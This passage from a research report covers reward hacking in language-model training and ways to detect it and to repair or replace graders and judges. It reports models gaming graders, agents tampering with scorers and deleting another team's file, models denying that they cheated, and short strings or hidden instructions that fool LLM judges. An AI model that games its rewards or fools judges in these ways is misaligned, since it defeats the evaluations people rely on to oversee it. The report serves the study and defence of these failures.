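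The researchers wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a model stating its reasoning. They made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop in code, and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use the first style, $f$:

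$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the alternative})$$

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

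They then applied the measure to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other authorities changed much less. Honesty followed the same pattern in a test where the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader's preferences, which mattered far less for the early checkpoint.

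Training against a fault can therefore succeed in two ways. The model may lose the tendency, or it may learn that the grader now penalizes the fault. The model behaves the same way in both cases while the grader is present, but in the second case the fault could return as soon as the model believes that the rewards have changed. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it on a repaired model. Their method could test it by fine-tuning one copy of the repaired model on documents in which graders reward the old fault and another on documents in which graders penalize it. If only the first copy relapses, the repair probably changed little besides the model's beliefs about grading.

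Many faults involve no such reasoning. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can hack its reward through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader. OpenAI's goblins seem to be such a habit, so simply counting how often they appear in responses to new prompts is a reasonable check.

Low rates of cheating in public tests are encouraging but don't show that repairing the model alone is enough. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 evaluation by the AI safety company Gray Swan, which ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. One agent, asked to free space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2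 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

These figures show that current training methods can produce capable agents that rarely cheat on such a test. They don't show how, since the companies could have improved their graders, their models or both. They also compare different companies' models, not one model before and after a repair. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. These figures don't establish a decline since then, because the two evaluations used different tasks.

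## Whether a different grader removes the flaw

The simplest way to change the grading is to use another judge, a larger one, or several that vote. The new grader stops rewarding a fault only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the old one. Judges from different companies share more mistakes than you might expect.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models against one judge and then showed the resulting wrong answers to other judges. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B was both the trained model and the judge. It wrote four answers to each GSM8K arithmetic problem and graded them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used direct preference optimization to make the accepted ones more likely.

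On 1,319 held-out problems, acceptance rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. The judge's verdicts caused the rise. When Zhou replaced them with a check against the correct answers and kept everything else the same, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes.

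The low accuracy is artificial. Zhou turned off the model's reasoning and told it to return only a short structured answer, which left plenty of room for error. That matters because acceptance can't exceed 1, so the gap between acceptance $A$ and accuracy $a$ has a ceiling:

$$A - a \le 1 - a$$

In a single run on related problems with reasoning turned on, accuracy started at 84% and the gap reached only 0.086. The judge was still poor, accepting 54% of the remaining wrong answers. The gap was small mostly because reasoning left fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept.

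Zhou also found the flaw where accuracy was low for ordinary reasons. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems. Before any training, it accepted 45% of its own wrong programs. When Zhou had it pick the one it rated best out of 16 programs for each problem, the gap between acceptance and accuracy grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share that passed the tests barely changed (27% to 29%).

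### Other judges, larger judges and panels

Zhou then gave the arithmetic answers to judges that were not used in training. The last column of the table gives $J$, the lead that correct answers have over wrong ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Lead $J$, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
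| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, so the model had not just learned the quirks of its own judge. Llama seems to have done best at rejecting wrong answers, but it also rejected many correct ones, accepting only about 65% of them. The largest Qwen judge kept the widest gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, but even that gap had shrunk by more than half. These figures come from the panel's best run. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

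Changing the judge before training helped somewhat. The final gap was 0.40 when the Qwen model trained against the Llama judge and 0.61 when it trained on its own verdicts (both measured on 128 problems). Training against the unanimous panel worked badly. The panel's false accepts rose from 41% to 73%, and those of the 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy didn't change.

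Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both the trained model and the judge. Acceptance rose in three of five runs, but in the other two, neither acceptance nor the false-accept rate increased.

### Why a unanimous panel still accepts wrong answers

A panel is useful when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only 12.5%. But suppose half the wrong answers look plausible and half don't, and each judge accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the others. Each still accepts half overall, but all three now accept $(0.8^3 + 0.2^3)/2 = 26\%$. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts $0.8^3$, or 51%. (These numbers are invented.)

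Zhou proves a general version. Let $s$ be how plausible a wrong answer looks and $q_i(s)$ the chance that judge $i$ accepts it. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\prod_i q_i(s)\right] \ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}_s\left[q_i(s)\right]$$

The left side is the panel's false-accept rate, and the right side is what that rate would be if the judges' mistakes were independent. The problem also affects majority votes and any other rule under which an extra acceptance can never turn a pass into a fail. Under these rules, making wrong answers more plausible can only make them more likely to pass.

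In the arithmetic experiment, if the graders' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards. It actually accepted 44% and 55%. Llama alone accepted 57% after training, so requiring Qwen and Gemma to agree as well lowered that rate by less than 2 percentage points.

Earlier work was more encouraging. Zhou cites studies by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) and Coste and colleagues (2024), which found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking, though Eisenstein and colleagues also found that some hacking remains. In 2024, Verga and colleagues reported that panels of smaller, varied judges outperformed single large judges on six datasets.

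Panels can still help when the members have different weaknesses. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), one kind of attack hid instructions to the judge inside an answer. It succeeded in 39% of cases against three varied judges and in 19% against seven. Panels from a single model family helped much less. Zhou's three-judge panel also did better than its best member on the programming problems, accepting 16% of wrong programs rather than 26%. The panel's rate was still 2.4 times what it would have been if the judges' errors were independent, and Zhou didn't train a model against this panel.

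### Making the judge answer first

Changing the order in which the judge worked helped far more than switching to a different judge. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the arithmetic problems without seeing a proposed answer. But when Zhou showed it one and told it to solve the problem itself and reject if unsure, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. False accepts fell to 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was in the prompt from the start.

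A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-accept rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

$$\rho^+ \le 1 - s_J$$

Here $s_J$ is the share of those problems that the judge solves. For this judge the limit was about 7%. A rate of 71.9% is about ten times that, so seeing the proposed answer must have changed the judge's conclusions, even though it was instructed to work independently.

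The method also worked with the Llama judge, whose lead $J$ rose from 0.08 to 0.91. When the proposed answer was hidden from the Qwen judge altogether, the judge accepted only 1.0% of wrong answers after training and still accepted 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The new reward prevented the fault, but the model's accuracy at arithmetic stayed roughly flat.

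Part of the benefit may come from extra reasoning. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved the problem before grading could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256.

The method needs an answer that a program can match. Two good essays or two sound pieces of medical advice can have almost no words in common, so a mismatch with the judge's own version would be little evidence that an answer is bad. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves that to future work.

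The judge must also be able to solve the problem. On the programming task, the gap was largest when the judge picked its favourite of 16 programs. Committing first made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse there (0.59 to 0.64) but helped the 8-billion-parameter judge (0.38 to 0.23). A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than 0.23.

The artificial setting matters most here because the arithmetic judge and the trained model were the same network. The judge could solve problems that the model got wrong only because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning. On problems that are hard for both, a judge of equal ability will often have no correct answer to commit to, so the fall from 71.9% to 1.2% is close to a best case.

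A different grader can also miss mistakes that it shares with the model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used strong models as judges, marking other models' answers against each judge's own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also understated the accuracy of better models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

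### Where shared mistakes come from

Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither.

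More recent judges show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated ones are worth:

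$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At the same average correlation $\bar\rho$, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 1.8, because the effective number levels off at $1/\bar\rho$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Together, the judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly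 more alike.

Using judges from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. In Hossain and colleagues' data, errors correlated about as strongly between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). Pairing a frontier judge with a smaller open model lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller judges were less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

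Similar training data could explain these shared errors, but Hossain and colleagues didn't identify the cause. In a small experiment with three base models, they found that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning made the judges' errors slightly less correlated.

For reward models, direct evidence shows that the base model is one source. In a study published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Christian and colleagues first examined ten leading reward models that other developers had built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. On average, five of the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring answers were about relationships, such as "Love", and none were about individual achievement or freedom. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 answers about relationships and 2.3 about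 individual achievement or freedom.

The researchers found the same difference in the base models, before any training as graders. It grew with model size in nearly every case, so a larger model from the same family may have a stronger bias. Two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's behaviour. A team that replaces one Llama-based reward model with another will probably keep this bias, while switching to Gemma would replace it with a different one.

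A grader can also pick up a bias from the model that supplied its training data. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small judge, one on GPT-4's evaluations and the other on GPT-3.5's. They tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer. The judge trained on GPT-4's evaluations chose correctly in 18% of pairs, compared with 27% for the judge trained on GPT-3.5's, although it was slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons. With a second training set, the figures were 25% and 31%. All four are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so these answers would probably have fooled a small judge anyway, and training on GPT-4's evaluations made the judge choose wrongly more often.

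*Preference Leakage* (2025) proposes a test for a related bias, a judge's preference for models trained on its own outputs. It trains small models on data from different large ones, then measures whether each large model, acting as judge, gives a higher win rate to the small model trained on its data. A company that uses the same model, or closely related ones, to generate training data and to grade has reason to run this test.

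### The short strings that fooled judges in 2025

Some flaws vary much more between judges, so switching to a different judge can remove them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one such flaw when a training run collapsed. The trained model had begun to answer with little more than "Solution" or "Thought process:", and its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting these responses even though it was given the correct answer each time.

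The researchers tried ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted the strings as correct answers.

| Judge | Average | Highest for any string and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 58% |
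| OpenAI o1 | 6% | 37% |

Replacing Qwen2.5-72B with a much smaller model from the same family would have removed most of this flaw. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models accepted the strings at low rates and judged real answers well, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted the strings more often. Size had the opposite effect on a different flaw in Zhou's and Wang's experiments, where larger judges from the same family held up better against convincing wrong solutions.

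The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the strings less than 1% of the time on a general set of questions but 28% of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems. A judge that passes this test on one kind of prompt can therefore fail it on another.

Having the judge reason first and taking a vote over five attempts had equally unpredictable effects. It cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's rate from 51% to 5% on the general questions, but raised the smaller judge's from 13% to 88% on GSM8K. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge could only compare the response with the correct answer, worked better on mathematics. It reduced the larger judge's rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. Zhao and colleagues also retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge with 20,000 extra examples of empty opening sentences, labelled as wrong. The retrained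 judge accepted the test strings 0.1% of the time, although none had appeared in its training data.

Newer judges can still accept fixed strings that contain no solution. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, found such strings that worked on judges including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They searched for new strings, so their results don't show whether those judges would accept a lone colon.

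Other biases are common to the current judges that researchers have compared. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that adding fake citations to answers changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes out its judgement, including Claude Opus with extended reasoning. It changed 17–25% of the verdicts of Kev-4B, a small model of a different type. By contrast, *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges for 12 biases and found that susceptibility varied substantially between judges. Whether replacing a grader will help therefore depends on the flaw and the pair of graders.

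### A test to run before a swap

A team can measure this directly by giving the new grader the answers that the old one got wrong. It should take them from the end of the last training run, because by then the model has learned what the old grader lets through. The result to look at is the repeat rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{old grader's known errors that the new grader repeats}}{\text{old grader's known errors tested}}$$

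If $R$ is 0.8, the new grader would still misgrade four out of five of those answers, and the next training run would give the model much the same incentive as the last. The new grader's error rate on similar answers that the old one graded correctly is a useful comparison. If $R$ is much higher than that rate, the two graders' errors are related. If both are high, the new grader is generally unreliable on answers of this kind.

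Zhou's figures put a minimum on $R$ for each possible replacement. After training, the old judge accepted 90.6% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-14B accepted 76.6%. The old judge rejected only 9.4%, so both judges must have accepted at least 67.2%, which makes $R$ at least $67.2/90.6$, or 74%. The same calculation gives at least 52% for Llama and 91% for Gemma. For the judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, $R$ was at most about 1%.

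The test should cover both false accepts and false rejects. A grader that rejects everything never repeats a false accept, so the team also needs to check how many correct answers the new grader passes. If the original problem was false rejects, the team should collect those errors. The five-judge jury in Yue and Vance's experiments would have failed a test built from false rejects, because it kept most of its members' false rejects. For a reward model, the equivalent is to run the matched-pair test on the new reward model.

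About 100 known errors are enough for a first decision, because they estimate $R$ with a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. The errors should come from different prompts so that they don't all test the grader on the same mistake.

A low repeat rate shows that the old fault would lose most of its reward under the new grader. It doesn't measure flaws that only the new grader has, which the model may learn to exploit in the next training run. Testing a replacement grader on answers written before training can also make it look safer than it is. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of the wrong answers that Zhou's model wrote before training and 77% of those it wrote afterwards, even though Zhou's model had never trained against Qwen3-14B.

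## How to repair a grader and check the repair

If the available replacements repeat the old grader's mistakes, a team has to repair the old one. An LLM judge that grades checkable answers may only need to write its own answer before grading, as in Zhou's experiments. Reward models and rubrics need other repairs. The obvious repair for a reward model is to collect examples of the fault and retrain the model on them.

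### Retraining a reward model on its known faults

Baldo and colleagues tried this with a model that acts as a counsellor. Their reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons reflecting the preferences of clinical psychologists. When they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model against it for 200 steps, the reward kept rising, but the model's score on MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Its replies had become formulaic. About 60% began with "Okay", up from almost none, and they often ended by offering the patient two options.

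A separate run had given the researchers a list of 20 such faults and many replies that showed them. They looked for replies with none of the faults that scored in the top quarter under the existing reward model, then paired each one with a faulty reply to the same prompt. This added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model got 78.61% of its test comparisons right, compared with 78.48% before. When the researchers trained the counsellor against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

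Retraining may have had an effect even though accuracy was nearly identical. If few of the test comparisons involve the listed faults, accuracy will stay about the same whether or not the reward model has learned to mark those faults down. Accuracy on new pairs that differ in one of the faults would be more informative, but Baldo and colleagues don't report it.

They describe the faults in the new run as mostly different from the old ones. Some clearly are, such as curt sign-offs like "Talk soon," which look like an overcorrection because many of the original faults were forms of padding. But asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words before asking a question appear on both lists under the same names. The retraining therefore seems to have left some old faults in place and allowed new ones. The lists don't show how often each fault occurred, so it isn't clear which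 group did more harm.

The choice of pairs may have limited the repair. Every preferred reply had already scored well under the old reward model, so the new comparisons penalized the listed faults but rewarded whatever else that model overvalued. Having psychologists choose between the replies would avoid this problem but cost much more.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues propose leaving the reward model as it is and correcting the reward as faults appear. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 recent answers every five steps, along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the answers that training is about to reinforce. If it finds one in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a penalty, which is a short description of the fault that a judge can check in a single answer. A smaller judge then checks every answer against all the active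 penalties, and the reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the set of penalties active at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows fault $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so each fault lowers the score by half a point. If the reward model gives a fault a bonus of 0.3, the penalty turns it into a net loss of 0.2. If the bonus is 0.8, the fault still gains 0.3, and the penalty only slows its spread. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

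The researchers tested the method on counselling and on short stories, where the reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories.

| Task and benchmark | Reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval, 1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (MindEval, 1 to 6) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench, 0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
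| Stories (EQ-Bench, 0 to 100) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The model trained with the reward model alone eventually put the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to its reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end of training, 59% of its reasoning traces named the online forum that the prompts came from, up from 1% at the start. In counselling, its replies averaged more than four of the listed faults, compared with fewer than two for the model trained with penalties.

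GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also judged the benchmarks, so it might have favoured a model trained with those penalties. To check, the researchers had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Over the last 50 steps, the lead from using penalties was 0.45 points in GLM 5.2's ratings, and 0.46 and 0.64 in the other two models' ratings.

The main drawback is that the judge has to check every answer in every training step, though Baldo and colleagues argue that this still uses fewer resources than retraining the reward model and starting again. The method also can't stop a fault before it appears, and they tested it only on one task at a time. The judge sees only one reply at a time, too. Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmful only when most replies do it, but the method penalizes it just as much when it is rare.

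Retraining and penalties aren't exclusive. The penalties also improved results when the researchers used them with the retrained reward model.

### Subtracting a bias from the score

Some biases are simple enough to subtract from a reward model's scores without retraining. Fein and colleagues looked for such biases in four strong, recent reward models and an older, weaker one based on DeBERTa.

In a test for length bias, the models chose between a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. The older model chose the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. The newer models had the opposite bias. One from the Allen Institute for AI dropped from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct answer was padded. Its developers had chosen its training data to remove the usual preference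 for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also penalized answers that expressed doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The position of the correct answer in a list affected every model. On questions they could otherwise get right, the models preferred answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Their scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer matched the style of particular language models.

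The correction uses the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$ from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues average $\mathbf{h}$ over answers that have a feature and over answers that don't. The difference between the averages, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that stands for the feature. They then remove the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along this direction:

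$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, all of it goes. If the score is a weighted sum $r = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})$$

The correction subtracts the feature's strength in the answer, $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, multiplied by the weight the reward model gives it, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}$. About 500 examples were enough to find the feature's direction, $\mathbf{p}$, for most of the tests.

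The correction worked well for length and doubt. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on concise ones. The average penalty for expressing doubt fell from 22.6 points to roughly zero. Correcting for length, position and doubt together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction worked less well for position bias, which hardly changed in several models.

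Setting the strength $\alpha$ too high can make a reward model worse. In a related test, the researchers measured how strongly reward models' preference for confident statements correlated with the answer being correct. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$ but fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. For another, $\alpha = 1$ was enough to cut it from 0.35 to 0.13.

The correction worked poorly on sycophancy. When the researchers reduced the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions, the models also became less willing to agree with right ones, or got worse in some other way. This may be because both kinds of agreement lie along the same direction, so the subtraction lowers the score for both. Fein and colleagues think the bias towards particular writing styles is also too entangled with content for a correction this simple.

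### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Removing one bias can still make the trained model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with a length penalty. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B against a strong reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and did four runs for each value.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
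|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a team that checked only length and MMLU would have approved the repair. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the damage.

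A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. Deleting "I'm not certain, but" shortens an answer and makes it sound surer, and reward models tend to give surer answers higher scores. The largest penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens, was also severe. It took 2 points off an answer for 25 extra tokens, and on the Bradley–Terry scale a 2-point gap means that 88% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. A milder penalty might do less harm.

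A simplified case from the same work shows when a repair will backfire. Suppose that the reward adds up length, confidence and quality, and that all three follow a bell curve across the starting model's answers. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then raises the average of any feature in proportion to its covariance with the features the reward includes. Removing length from the reward changes the average of feature $j$ by

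$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\, j)}{\beta}$$

Quality falls if longer answers tend to be better, and confidence rises if they tend to be less confident. These effects depend on the covariance in the starting model's own answers, which can be quite different from the covariance in a fixed set of test answers. The same repaired reward model can therefore help one trained model and harm another, with identical test results in both cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed only on a fixed test set can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every test answer.

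The researchers also surveyed 30 published repairs of this kind. None had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. They retested one that cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four stronger reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them the correlation was larger in magnitude than before the repair. The same-prompt correlation is the one that matters, because training compares answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues' correction did better in the retest, improving the chosen answers for four of the five reward models.

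### Rewriting a rubric

To separate a judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. The table shows how many of those credits all three rejected.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
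|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A stronger judge is therefore a sensible first repair. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it treated something the answer implied or left out as if the answer had stated it, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the specific claim. Editing the criteria might prevent some of these mistakes. For example, a criterion with two requirements could be split into two criteria, so that an answer meeting only one requirement gets credit only for that one. The study didn't test such edits.

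Using the stronger judge didn't fix the rubric. After a model was trained with that judge on medical questions, frontier judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

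About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, but putting more weight on the other criteria probably wouldn't be enough to fix it. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that answers met by 14.9 points and lowered the share for correctness and things to avoid by 2.0. If the two groups had equal weight, the trained model would still have scored about 6 points higher than the original. The second group would need roughly 88% of the weight before the trained model scored lower. (This is only a rough guide, because a model trained under different weights would behave differently.) The existing criteria barely reflected the drop in quality, so the rubric needs new ones that do, such as criteria for false claims, irrelevant material and needless length. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding targeted criteria like these but haven't tried it.

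### Dropping criteria at random

Another repair keeps the list of criteria but varies which ones count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the score at each training step, always keeping at least three. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. The judge still checks the full list in one call, so the change adds no grading compute.

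The idea is to make narrow exploits less dependable. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, let $\delta_k$ be the answer's result on it minus the group's average, and let $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$ be the answer's lead over its group. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{dropout}}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_{\text{dropout}}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

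Two answers might each lead their group by 1 point, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With $f = 0.5$, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and only 0.16 for the second. Training therefore gets a much noisier signal from an answer that exploits a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

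Researchers trained Qwen3 models on rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the score from Claude peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and averaged 50.4% between steps 400 and 600. Dropping half the rubric criteria raised that late average to 57.4%. On medical questions, it raised the late average only from 28.2% to 30.1%. The peak score changed little in both cases.

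Dropout therefore mainly protects against training too long. Stopping at the peak with the ordinary rubric would have given a score of 67.5% on the science questions, well above the average late in training with dropout. Scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it.

Dropping too much also hurts. With 60% dropout, performance on medical questions late in training was slightly worse than with no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group did even worse, possibly because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

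Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, both drop out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which gave better results for every model size they tested.

### Paying for good behaviour only when the answer is correct

Rewards for behaviour can make a model's answers less accurate, even when each reward seems reasonable. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a search agent with a reward that added points for correctness to points for behaviour such as supporting answers with sources. At one stage the training score was about 0.50 and rising, but the share of answers that exactly matched the key had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to produce the rewarded behaviour because it was easier than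 answering correctly.

Lowering the weight on behaviour would shrink the problem, but a wrong answer could still earn points. Verma instead multiplied the behaviour points by a factor that depends on correctness:

$$R = c + c\,\sigma(c)\,B$$

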